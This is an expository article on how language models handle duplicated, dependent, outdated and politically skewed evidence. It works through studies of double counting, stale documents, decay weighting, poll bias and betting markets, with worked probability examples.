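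Their software, which looks for shared five-word sequences, caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had rewritten. Comparing names, dates and numbers caught 91% of those rewrites, but only 17% of pairs of real news articles that drew on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own. So a search system can remove most reprints automatically but will miss many other connections between sources.

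### Copies treated as confirmation

Metales and colleagues also tested whether language models mistake copies of a claim for confirmation of it. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no stored knowledge to check them against. The table shows how often each model accepted a claim as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and a note that they are one source |
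|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Three copies of a report add no new evidence, so they should be about as convincing as one. But they persuaded the two smaller models far more often than a single report did. The effect didn't simply grow with the number of copies, since ten persuaded the models less often than three. When phi4 could also answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the claims after one report and for only 4% after three copies.

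Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake. It had accepted 64% of claims based on one report, and the note only meant that the three copies should count as one report. But with the note, it accepted none of the claims, and it also rejected every true claim about invented people. It seems to have read the note as a warning that the story was false.

### A test with an exact answer

Experiments like this can show that copies influence a model, but not how confident it should be when reports are partly dependent. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes an experiment in which the model estimates the probability that a hidden state is 1 rather than 0, and the correct probability can be calculated.

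1. The state is 1 with a prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75%.
2. Two sources each take a reading of the state, which is right with probability $a$.
3. Each source issues three reports of its reading. Each report is reversed with probability $e$, independently of the others.

Each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers change $a$ and $e$ together to set the dependence $\delta$, the correlation between whether two reports from one source are correct. At $\delta = 0$, the reports are independent even though they are attributed to the same source. At $\delta = 1$, a source's three reports always agree, so the second and third add no information. The prompt gives the model all of these numbers.

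At $\delta = 0.3$, for example, $a$ is 0.749 and $e$ is 0.199. The chance that one source says 1 three times is

$$0.749 \times 0.801^3 + 0.251 \times 0.199^3 = 0.387$$

if the state is 1, and 0.135 if it is 0. The three reports therefore multiply the odds by 2.87. One report multiplies them by 0.65 / 0.35 = 1.86, and $1.86^{1.7}$ is about 2.87, so the three agreeing reports are worth 1.7 independent ones.

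| Dependence $\delta$ | Worth of three agreeing reports | Clemen and Winkler's formula | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 65% |

The formula is slightly too high in the middle because it assumes normally distributed errors, whereas these reports are either right or wrong.

Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 of these problems, 744 at each level of dependence. Each model answered each problem once without advice and once with an instruction to count each source once, using only the earliest of its three reports. The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between the model's probability and the correct one. This equals the amount by which the model's expected Brier score exceeds the best possible one.

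| | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the instruction, $\delta = 0$ | 744 of 744 | 744 of 744 | 727 of 744 | 165 of 744 |
| Weight of three agreeing reports without advice, $\delta = 0$ (correct: 3.0) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| The same, $\delta = 1$ (correct: 1.0) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Change in error with the instruction, $\delta = 0$ | +0.044 | +0.044 | +0.030 | −0.014 |
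| The same, $\delta = 1$ | 0 | 0 | −0.030 | −0.003 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, which made their answers less accurate. Without it, all but one of their 1,488 answers at $\delta = 0$ were within 0.001 of the correct probability. The added error of 0.044 is about a third of 0.133, the Brier score a perfect forecaster would expect on these problems.

Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, so the instruction helped it when the reports were strongly dependent but hurt it otherwise. GPT-6 Luna most often answered with just the prior. The instruction made it use the reports a little more, which reduced its error at $\delta = 0$, although it rarely followed the instruction correctly. Haiku and Luna ran with extended reasoning off, which may explain part of the gap between them and the other two models.

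### The cost of discounting too much

Because the correct answers are known, Shao and colleagues could also calculate the error of a rule without asking any model to apply it.

| Rule | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.3$ | $\delta = 0.6$ | $\delta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report as independent | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
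| Count each source's majority view once | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

Ignoring independent reports can add more error than double counting dependent ones (0.045 against 0.030). Suppose the prior is 50%, the six reports are independent, and all of them are 1. The correct probability is 98%, but counting each source once gives 78%. A model that answers 78% has ignored four useful reports, though its answer may look suitably cautious.

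However, more than half of the harm the instruction does at $\delta = 0$ comes from using the earliest report. If a source reports 1 and then 0 twice, the instruction keeps the 1. Using each source's majority report avoids this and does less than half as much harm. With moderate or strong dependence, it is also much better than counting every report. So these results are evidence against this instruction more than against counting related sources once in general.

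The researchers also tried a note telling the model that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid both kinds of error. The note never increased the error by more than 0.0002 in the four main models, but it also helped little. It reduced Haiku's error at full dependence by only 0.003, while the instruction reduced it by 0.030.

The best models may not handle related web pages this well. The prompt told them exactly how dependent the reports were, which made the task a probability calculation, whereas a model that reads web pages usually has to work out for itself which ones are related. In a follow-up, the researchers described the dependence only in words. Opus then came within 0.001 of the original answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both when they had the numbers. Some of these differences are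 unavoidable, because nobody could calculate the original answer from the words alone.

### Passage boundaries and prior beliefs

How a retrieval system divides text can also change how much weight a source gets. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave four small open-weight models 160 words of evidence for one side of a disputed question. They varied how the text was split into records but kept the words and their order the same. When all the words came from one source, presenting them as four records instead of one raised the probability of that side by 10–33 points. When they came from four sources, combining them into one record lowered it by 9–32 points.

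Much of this effect may come from the extra labels and separators around each record. When the researchers kept these the same in both versions, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points. Some effects reversed in another test, with fictional products. Splitting one source into four records reduced its influence on Mistral-7B by 4 points, and merging four sources into one increased their influence on Qwen3-8B by 4 points. In Shao and colleagues' test, rearranging the six reports under headings for their sources hardly changed the four models' average error.

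Liu and colleagues propose grouping passages by origin before the model reads them, removing duplicates within each group, and limiting each group's total weight. This would stop a long article from gaining influence just because a system had cut it into four chunks. But someone still has to identify the groups and set the limit, and Shao and colleagues' results show that a limit of one report per source can be too low.

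How far evidence moves a model also depends on what the model believed before. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe the probability of an answer $y$ after new evidence as

$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w}\, e^{\phi(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ is its probability before the evidence, $w$ is the weight of this earlier belief, and $\phi(y)$ is the push from the evidence. Under Bayes' rule, $w$ is 1. On arithmetic questions, they measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65. With a weight of 0.4, a model that favoured one of two answers by 90% to 10% would treat this as about 71% to 29%, even before counting the push from the new evidence.

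Across twelve models, the most persuasive wrong answers were those the model was already likely to give. In one example, a calculator gives 4 × 28 + 15 as 137 instead of 127. If the model tends to make the same mistake, the calculator's answer will seem to confirm it. A model should also be careful when a web page agrees with its stored knowledge, because the two may not be independent. The model may have learned the claim from the same consultancy report that the page relies on, or a similar model may have written the page.

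Kawada and Kellis also found that the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one. The count-once instruction similarly helped some models and harmed others, so developers need to test a correction for double counting on the model that will use it.

### More articles and higher forecasts

More coverage of a possible event in ordinary news can raise a model's estimate of how likely the event is. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) had small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters forecast 500 events, such as whether a team would win its league, using news published before each forecast. The average forecast was 20% when the model had no articles and 46% when it had three to five, but only 15% of the events happened.

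Events with more coverage might really be more likely, which could explain part of this difference. But forecasts also rose when the researchers gave the same model the same 500 questions with and without a news search:

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no search | 0.33 | 0.159 | 0.707 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with search | 0.49 | 0.250 | 0.722 |
| Hermes-3-8B, no search | 0.42 | 0.192 | 0.719 |
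| Hermes-3-8B, with search | 0.48 | 0.226 | 0.750 |
| A constant forecast of 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.127 | 0.5 |

The news made both models slightly better at ranking events by likelihood, but the probabilities they gave were much too high. Journalists write about possible mergers and resignations whether or not they happen, so several articles about one may be only weak evidence that it will. Lu and Zhang removed duplicate web addresses but didn't check whether articles shared an origin, so it isn't clear how much of the increase in probabilities was due to copies.

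Who published an article didn't seem to matter to the models. In a separate test, Lu and Zhang labelled the same set of articles, written by a language model, as coming from major news agencies, obscure sites or the most common outlets in their collection. The articles raised Qwen's forecasts by 0.21 or 0.22 in all three cases.

Two changes reduced the problem with ordinary news. A prompt that stressed how rarely such events happen and a stricter filter for relevant articles together improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.184. Taking the median of separate forecasts, one from each article and one made without any, improved it from 0.250 to 0.222. Both scores are still worse than the 0.159 Qwen achieved without reading any news.

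## Evidence that has gone out of date

The newspaper article that put support for the congestion charge at 38% is five years old. Suppose it also gives the daily charge for a car, £8, and the date the council voted for the scheme. Public opinion may have shifted since then and the council may have changed the charge, but the date of the vote can't have changed, so no single discount for the article's age would suit all three facts. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) makes a similar point about studies of AI systems: a study's age doesn't determine how far to discount it, so reviewers should judge each claim separately.

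### Drift, replacement and permanence

**Drift.** Suppose support for the charge moves up or down at random each day, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and each day's movement is independent of the others. The variances add up, so after $t$ days the change has a standard deviation of

$$0.3\sqrt{t}$$

That is 1.5 points after 25 days and about 13 points after five years. If the original survey also had an error of 3 points, the article alone gives a 90% interval for today's support of about 16–60%. The interval is still centred on 38%, because support is as likely to have risen as fallen.

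Over long periods this model exaggerates, since a random walk would eventually take support below 0% or above 100%. Many quantities instead tend to return to a typical level. For a quantity like this, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, give the variance that remains $t$ years after a measurement:

$$S\,(1 - e^{-2\kappa t}) + v\,e^{-2\kappa t}$$

Here $S$ is the quantity's long-run variance, $v$ is the variance of the measurement's error, and $\kappa$ is the rate at which the quantity returns to its long-run average. Suppose support in cities like this one averages 50% with a standard deviation of 8 points, and $\kappa$ is 0.2 a year. After five years, the expected gap between support and 50% has shrunk from 12 points to 4.4, so the estimate moves from 38% to 45.6%. Its standard deviation rises from 3 points to 7.5, and could never exceed 8.

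A rule applies in full until it is replaced. If replacements happen at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability that a rule still stands after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Suppose a five-year-old source gives a council charge as £8, and such charges are replaced at a rate of 10% a year. The probability that the charge still stands is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so the model should assign 61% to exactly £8 and divide the other 39% among other amounts. An interval of £7–9 would express this poorly, because a new charge could easily be £12. If the date of the change is known, the formula is unnecessary, because £8 is correct only before that date.

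The date of the vote doesn't change, so a model doesn't need to be less certain of it because the article is old. The newspaper may have misprinted the date, but the article's age doesn't make that more likely. The same applies to other questions about the past. If a user asks what drivers paid five years ago, the old article may be the best source available.

### One outdated document

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested how models handle the second kind of change, using 317 real cases in which official sources reversed an earlier position. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In one legal case, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies.

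The researchers first asked each question without any documents and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then added a one-line statement of the old position, with its year, and asked again. On medical questions, the statement overturned 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's, although the prompt contained no instruction to trust it. In the other three fields, it overturned 15–17% of Llama's and 29–44% of Qwen's.

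When a model already has evidence that advice was reversed, a document written before the reversal gives it little reason to change its answer. Suppose the model assigns an 80% probability to the claim that doctors stopped recommending a treatment in 2020. A document from 2018 would recommend the treatment whether or not the advice changed later, so the probability should stay at 80%. A document from 2025 that recommends the treatment would be a good reason to lower it.

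Two additions to the prompt made the problem worse. Calling the old statement "most current" raised Qwen's medical figure from 37% to 61% but had no clear effect on Llama. Telling the models to follow the documentation when it conflicted with their prior knowledge raised the figures to 75% for Qwen and 66% for Llama.

In a stress test, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers (89%) when given one outdated document. This rate isn't comparable with the 30% and 37%. Ahmed and colleagues don't name the prompt for this test, but they report it alongside results that used the instruction to follow the documentation, so GPT-5.5 very probably received that instruction too. If so, the result partly measures how closely the model follows instructions. GPT-5.5 kept most of its answers in the other fields, changing 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

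Each of six open-weight models gave the current answer to at least 86 of the 87 medical questions when given the same instruction and an up-to-date document. So the models can use documents, but they don't reliably distinguish current ones from outdated ones when they answer. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B separately about each document's status, it called all 87 outdated documents superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When it answered the medical questions under the instruction, an outdated document still led it to change 35 of its 53 correct answers.

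### Publication dates and expiry dates

For 50 of the reversals, official sources state when the old position stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues used these to test whether a model takes the date into account. They asked each question twice with the same evidence and the same two possible answers, and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. One date fell before the old position expired and the other after. The measure is

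$$G = P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{still valid}) - P(\text{old answer} \mid \text{expired})$$

A model that always switches at the right time scores 100 points, and one that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |

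With dates alone, even the two large models rarely switched. Qwen switched on 6 of the 50 reversals and Llama on 7. A publication date shows how old a document is but not how long its advice lasted, so the model has to recall when the advice changed. Once the prompt states the expiry date, the model only has to compare two dates. The researchers found that the attention heads involved in this comparison also help the large models compare dates in ordinary tasks and check numbers against a threshold.

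Some of the failure to switch may be reasonable. If 10% of rules are replaced each year, a rule is more likely than not to remain in force for almost seven years. A model that hasn't retained a particular change should keep giving the old answer for that long, with falling confidence. As in the binder experiment, the models' choices alone wouldn't show whether their confidence fell.

### Old and new versions together

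Retrieving the current version doesn't solve the problem if the old one comes with it. Murshed (2026) points out in *StaleBench* that a similarity search can't identify the current version, because every version matches the question.

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, used 74 questions to measure how an obsolete statement affects accuracy. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower ones. When the set contained the newest fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered every question correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the obsolete answer.

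Age may not be the only cause, because the new facts were invented and many of the obsolete ones were true in the real world. In one case, the old statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and the new one named Thomas Kyd. The models' stored knowledge would have biased them towards Beaumarchais whichever statement came first.

One remedy is to delete superseded facts before the search. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports four tests on changing software facts. When the model had to answer, it gave the superseded answer 15–40% of the time with ordinary retrieval and 0–3% of the time after deletion. But deletion can do harm if the system misjudges what has expired. In an example from *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, then replaced it when the user caught a cold.

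### Weighting evidence by age

A gentler approach is to give older facts less weight. In Chronofy, Syed and colleagues calculate the weight of a fact as

$$w = q\,c\,e^{-\beta t}$$

where $q$ is the source's reliability, $c$ is the system's confidence in the match before it allows for age, and $\beta$ is a decay rate for facts of that type. Facts whose weight falls below a threshold never reach the model.

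The decay rate $\beta$ sets how quickly a measurement loses weight as it ages. For a quantity that returns to a typical level at rate $\kappa$, $\beta$ should be $2\kappa$, because the information in a measurement of age $t$ shrinks by the factor $e^{-2\kappa t}$. With $\kappa$ at 0.2 per year, a five-year-old poll would keep $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of its weight. For a permanent fact, $\beta$ should be zero. In a test on hospital records, the best decay rate was zero for diagnoses and highest for laboratory results.

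Chronofy also caps confidence in an answer at the lowest weight among the facts it relies on. This cap doesn't work as an ordinary probability. The poll suggests that most adults don't support the charge, and capping confidence in that answer at 14% would imply at least an 86% chance that most do. The rule comes from a logic that, like belief functions, would assign that 86% to neither answer. A model that reports probabilities should instead discount the poll in the usual way.

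Decay weighting can go wrong in several ways:

- **Questions about the past.** On 897 questions about news events, plain retrieval gave 45.0% correct answers, and favouring recent pages lowered this to 38.1%. Favouring pages close to the time the question was about raised it to 48.8% when the researchers supplied that time, but only to 45.9% when software had to work it out.
- **Sudden changes.** With a $\beta$ of 0.1 a year, a page written the day before a rule changed keeps almost all its weight. A rule that has stood for 20 years and is still in force keeps only 14%.
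- **Wrong dates.** Ahmed and colleagues tested a system that ranked documents by similarity and recency, with a small bonus for wording that signals a replacement. With correct dates, the share of correct answers that outdated documents overturned fell by 4.6–10 points, though it was still 53–61%. With incorrect dates, the system never ranked the up-to-date document first.

A low weight isn't a reliable sign of a wrong answer either. In the news test, Chronofy's measure of how current the evidence was separated right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.479. The model's own confidence scored 0.556. All the pages in that test were relevant to the question, which may have left little variation for the measure to use.

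### Checking whether a document is still in force

A system can look up whether a rule or technical standard has been replaced. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models that judge other models' answers do this well. They used RFCs, the documents that define internet standards, because the publisher records which RFC replaced which. The judges saw 48 answers that cited a replaced RFC as current, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new RFCs.

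With a correct record of replacements, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, about as well as a simple lookup would. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". The table shows how many of those 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
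| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, even though they could still read about both RFCs. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" helped little. Claude caught 11, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Gemini caught 6 and Gemma caught none.

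The absence of a recorded replacement is evidence that a rule still stands, but its strength depends on how complete the record is. The chance that the council has replaced the £8 charge was 39%. If a record contains only half of all replacements and doesn't list one for this charge, the chance falls to

$$\frac{0.39 \times 0.5}{0.39 \times 0.5 + 0.61} = 0.24$$

With a record that is 99% complete, it would fall to 0.6%.

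The warning that the record was incomplete also introduced some errors. The test included 48 correct answers citing RFCs that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Given the incomplete record without the warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini never mistook these RFCs for replaced ones. With the warning, GPT-5.5 did so 8 times and Gemini 6 times, the same as with no record. They seem to have gone back to judging from the texts alone, when combining the texts with the record would have been best.

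### Stored knowledge also goes out of date

A model that distrusts an old page could fall back on its stored knowledge, and a later section covers training models to do so. But stored knowledge can also be out of date. In Ahmed and colleagues' main medical comparison, all 12 models got at least 88% of long-settled reversals right, but only 61–90% of recent ones. The recent questions may also have been harder.

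A model's confidence barely indicates whether its knowledge is out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) tested six small models on facts such as who coaches a team or leads a government. Measures of confidence, uncertainty and consistency had average AUROCs of 0.49–0.56 for identifying the facts that had changed since each model's training data ended, where 0.5 is chance. This is to be expected, since the models learned the old answers from text that was correct at the time.

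A simple formula did better without looking at the model at all:

$$1 - e^{-\rho t}$$

Here $\rho$ is how many times a year the fact changed before the cutoff, and $t$ is the time from the cutoff to the date in the question. This is the same replacement formula, applied to the model's own knowledge. It scored 0.71 on facts with at least one earlier change, but no better than chance on the rest.

A classifier that read the models' internal states did better, at 0.80–0.93. The models therefore contain information about which facts have probably changed, but their confidence doesn't reflect it. If a system could look up only 20% of the questions, choosing them with the classifier would catch 63% of the outdated answers, compared with 49% using the formula and 45% using the model's uncertainty about its first token.

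Telling a model today's date may not be enough to make it treat its knowledge as old. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) put a different year in the prompt, and models then named that year as the current one in 94.6% of cases. The researchers also varied the year in sentences beginning "In 2025 there" to find the year at which models switched from "was" to "will". This switch moved to the new year in only 1.7% of cases. Verb tense is an indirect test, but the results suggest that a model can repeat the date correctly without using it elsewhere.

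*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' knowledge of medical guidelines declined gradually over time, with no sudden drop at the training cutoff. A model's knowledge may therefore omit a change made months before its training data ended.

Stored knowledge can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to age. Nicolaysen (2026), in *norregel*, asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on particular dates, without giving them any documents. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 46.7% of the time and gave an outdated value 6.5% of the time. Nearly all its other answers were also wrong, and most of those values appeared nowhere in the rule's recorded history. For such questions, last year's official table would probably be a better guide than the model's memory.

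When a page and a model's stored knowledge disagree about a rule, their dates can help decide between them. If a reliable page is newer than the training data, the rule has probably changed since training. If the page is older, the model may have learned about a later change, so the page is weak evidence against the stored knowledge. If both are old, the model can search again or give the figure with its date, such as "The charge was £8 five years ago, and there is about a 60% chance that it still is."

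## Evidence from politically skewed populations

A survey from last week can still mislead if the people who answered it differ politically from the people the question is about. The campaigners' mailing list is an extreme case, but milder versions of the problem affect most evidence about public opinion:

- **Polls** miss people who are hard to reach or don't want to talk. Supporters of a candidate who is behind, for example, are less likely to respond. Pollsters also have to guess who will vote.
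- **Online panels** often consist of volunteers, and many leave out people without internet access.
- **Comment threads** contain only people who cared enough to write, and one person can write many times.
- **Betting markets** give more weight to people who stake more money, so a few wealthy traders with the same leaning can move a price. Other traders can profit by betting against them, which limits the effect.

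### Errors that polls share

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls with the results of 608 US state-level elections for president, senator and governor between 1998 and 2014. All the polls came from the last three weeks of a campaign, when few voters were still changing their minds.

The polls' root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss, was about 3.5 points. A poll of 800 people usually reports a 95% margin of ±3.5 points, which implies a typical miss of 1.8 points, so the real errors were about twice as large. Intervals that allowed only for sampling error contained 73% of the results for Senate polls, 74% for governor polls and 88% for presidential polls, when they should have contained 95%.

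Much of the extra error was common to all the polls of an election. This shared bias averaged 2.1 points in either direction for Senate races, 2.3 for governors and 1.2 for presidential races. Polling firms tend to miss the same kinds of people and predict turnout in similar ways, so a surprise on election day affects them all. Over the whole period, though, the errors were centred near zero, favouring neither party. A forecaster who knew only this would have had reason to widen the uncertainty around an estimate, but not to shift the estimate itself.

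Suppose ten polls of 800 people each put a candidate at 52% on average in a two-way race. The sampling error of the average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{8000}} = 0.56 \text{ points}$$

The lead over 50% is 3.6 times the standard error, so the candidate seems almost certain to be ahead. If there is also a shared bias with a standard deviation of 2 points, averaging leaves it unchanged, as with the mailing list. The total standard deviation is then $\sqrt{0.56^2 + 2^2} = 2.08$ points, and the probability that the candidate is ahead falls to 83%.

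| Polls of 800 people, averaging 52% | Probability of a lead, sampling error only | With a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 83% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 84% |

With the shared bias, ninety extra polls add only one point of confidence. Even 83% may be too high for a Senate race. If biases are normally distributed, an average size of 2.1 points implies a standard deviation of 2.6 points, which would lower the probability to 77%.

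Polling errors are also correlated across races. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.50 between the biases for different offices in the same state, and they suggest that shared errors across states help explain the surprising 2016 election result. Suppose a candidate has an 83% chance of winning each of five states. The chance of losing all five is about 1 in 7,000 if the states are independent, but 17% if a single shared error decides all of them.

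### Why millions of replies can be worth a few hundred

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the error of an average from any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully:

$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the share of the population that responds and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of opinion in the population. The important term is $\rho$, the correlation between whether people respond and their opinion. Random sampling keeps $\rho$ close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people decide for themselves whether to respond.

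Suppose 2.3 million of a country's 230 million adults answer a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly divided. Then $f$ is 0.01 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.005, the error is

$$0.005 \times \sqrt{99} \times 0.5 = 0.025$$

or 2.5 points. A random sample of 400 people has a standard error of the same size. Meng's formula for the effective sample size gives a more exact figure:

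$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{99 \times 0.005^2} = 404$$

In this example, a correlation of only 0.005 means that 1.05% of supporters and 0.95% of opponents respond, which is enough for supporters to make up 52.5% of the replies. Meng estimated a negative correlation of about this size for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large 2016 survey.

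A researcher who treated the 2.3 million replies as a random sample would report a 95% margin of less than 0.1 points around an estimate that is 2.5 points off. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." As with the mailing list, ten times as many replies wouldn't correct the error if supporters remained about a tenth more likely to respond than opponents.

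*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three 2021 surveys with the US government's count of adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Replies | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
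| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 per survey | 4 points |

In April, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The smallest survey did best, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. Its organisers recruited people by post from a list of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to those who lacked them.

However, small surveys aren't always accurate. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) reports that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany missed the vaccination rate among adults under 60 by more than their stated errors allowed, and 24 of those overestimated it.

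A biased survey can also get the trend wrong. A constant bias cancels out in the difference between two of a survey's results, but the biases of the two big US surveys grew as vaccination spread, so both surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

### How large a margin to add

A pollster who makes no assumptions about the people who didn't respond can learn almost nothing. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows this with a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 registered voters, and 1,532 responded, or about 1.4%. Among those who named Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, with a conventional 95% margin of error of ±2.5 points.

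Their total margin of error is the largest root mean square error that the assumptions allow. If $r$ is the response rate, $n$ the number of replies and $w$ the width of the range in which non-respondents' support for Trump could lie, it is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r^2}{n} + (1-r)^2 w^2}$$

With no assumptions, $w$ is 1, and the second term is so large that the number of replies hardly matters. The last row of the table uses a slightly different formula because its assumption compares non-respondents with respondents.

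| Assumption about non-respondents | Estimate for Trump | Total margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 |
| 30–70% of them support Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is 0–10 points lower than respondents' | 49.5% | ±5.1 |

These figures aren't on the same scale as the conventional margin, which is 1.96 standard errors. The comparable figure for sampling error alone is 1.3 points.

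A margin of ±49.3 is right for someone who knows nothing about non-respondents, but a forecaster with access to past election results knows more. If non-respondents often differed from respondents by tens of points, final polls would typically miss by more than 3.5 points. A model that attached the widest margin to every poll would ignore useful evidence. Still, the table shows that the width depends mostly on an assumption about non-respondents that news reports rarely mention.

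The opposite approach is to double the reported margin, based on the 2018 result from Shirani-Mehr and colleagues. In the comments on *Survey Statistics*, a January 2026 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Raphael Nishimura objected that bias doesn't usually shrink as a sample grows, and that large surveys of volunteers often have larger total errors than small, careful ones. Gelman, a co-author of the 2018 paper, agreed that the factor of two was a convenient summary and shouldn't become a general rule.

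In the vaccine surveys, doubling the margin of error for 1,000 random replies gives about ±6 points, enough to cover the Axios–Ipsos error of 4. For 250,000 replies, it gives ±0.4 points, too little to cover the error of 17. Doubling also fails for averages of polls. In the ten-poll example, it would still leave a 96% chance of a lead.

Adding a separate allowance for bias, as in the 83% calculation, therefore seems better than multiplying the sampling error. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest basing this allowance on the average errors of past polls. That works for election polls, which can be checked against election results, but few comment threads or opinion surveys have a record of past errors.

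### Prices from political betting markets

A politically skewed group of traders can still forecast well. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared forecasts of the 2024 US elections and found that every market-based forecast of the national race was more accurate than every poll-based model. In Pennsylvania, the betting exchange Polymarket averaged a Brier score of 0.181 over the last month of the campaign, compared with 0.226 for *The Economist* and 0.251 for FiveThirtyEight.

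This is weaker evidence than it looks. Trump won all seven battleground states, so a market that leaned towards him for any reason, including its traders' politics, would have scored well in all of them. All the daily scores also depend on the same few results. Markets on individual House districts, which attracted little money, were less accurate. A model should probably give more weight to a heavily traded market than to a thinly traded one, but one election isn't enough to determine how much more.

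### Slanted text in models' forecasts

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, used betting markets to measure how slanted text changes a model's probabilities. They used 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine, 65 of them about whether one side would control a certain place by a certain date. The models predicted each market's later price, first from the question and recent prices alone, and in another version with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments as well.

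On the questions about territory, three models overestimated the chance of a Russian capture relative to the market, by an average of 2.0 points without the extra material and 3.4 points with it. The increase was 2.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini, and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the increase for Flash could be due to chance. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the overestimate in all three models but didn't consistently make their forecasts more accurate.

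The market was biased too, overestimating Russian captures by 3.5 points, so the models' true errors were probably larger than these figures.

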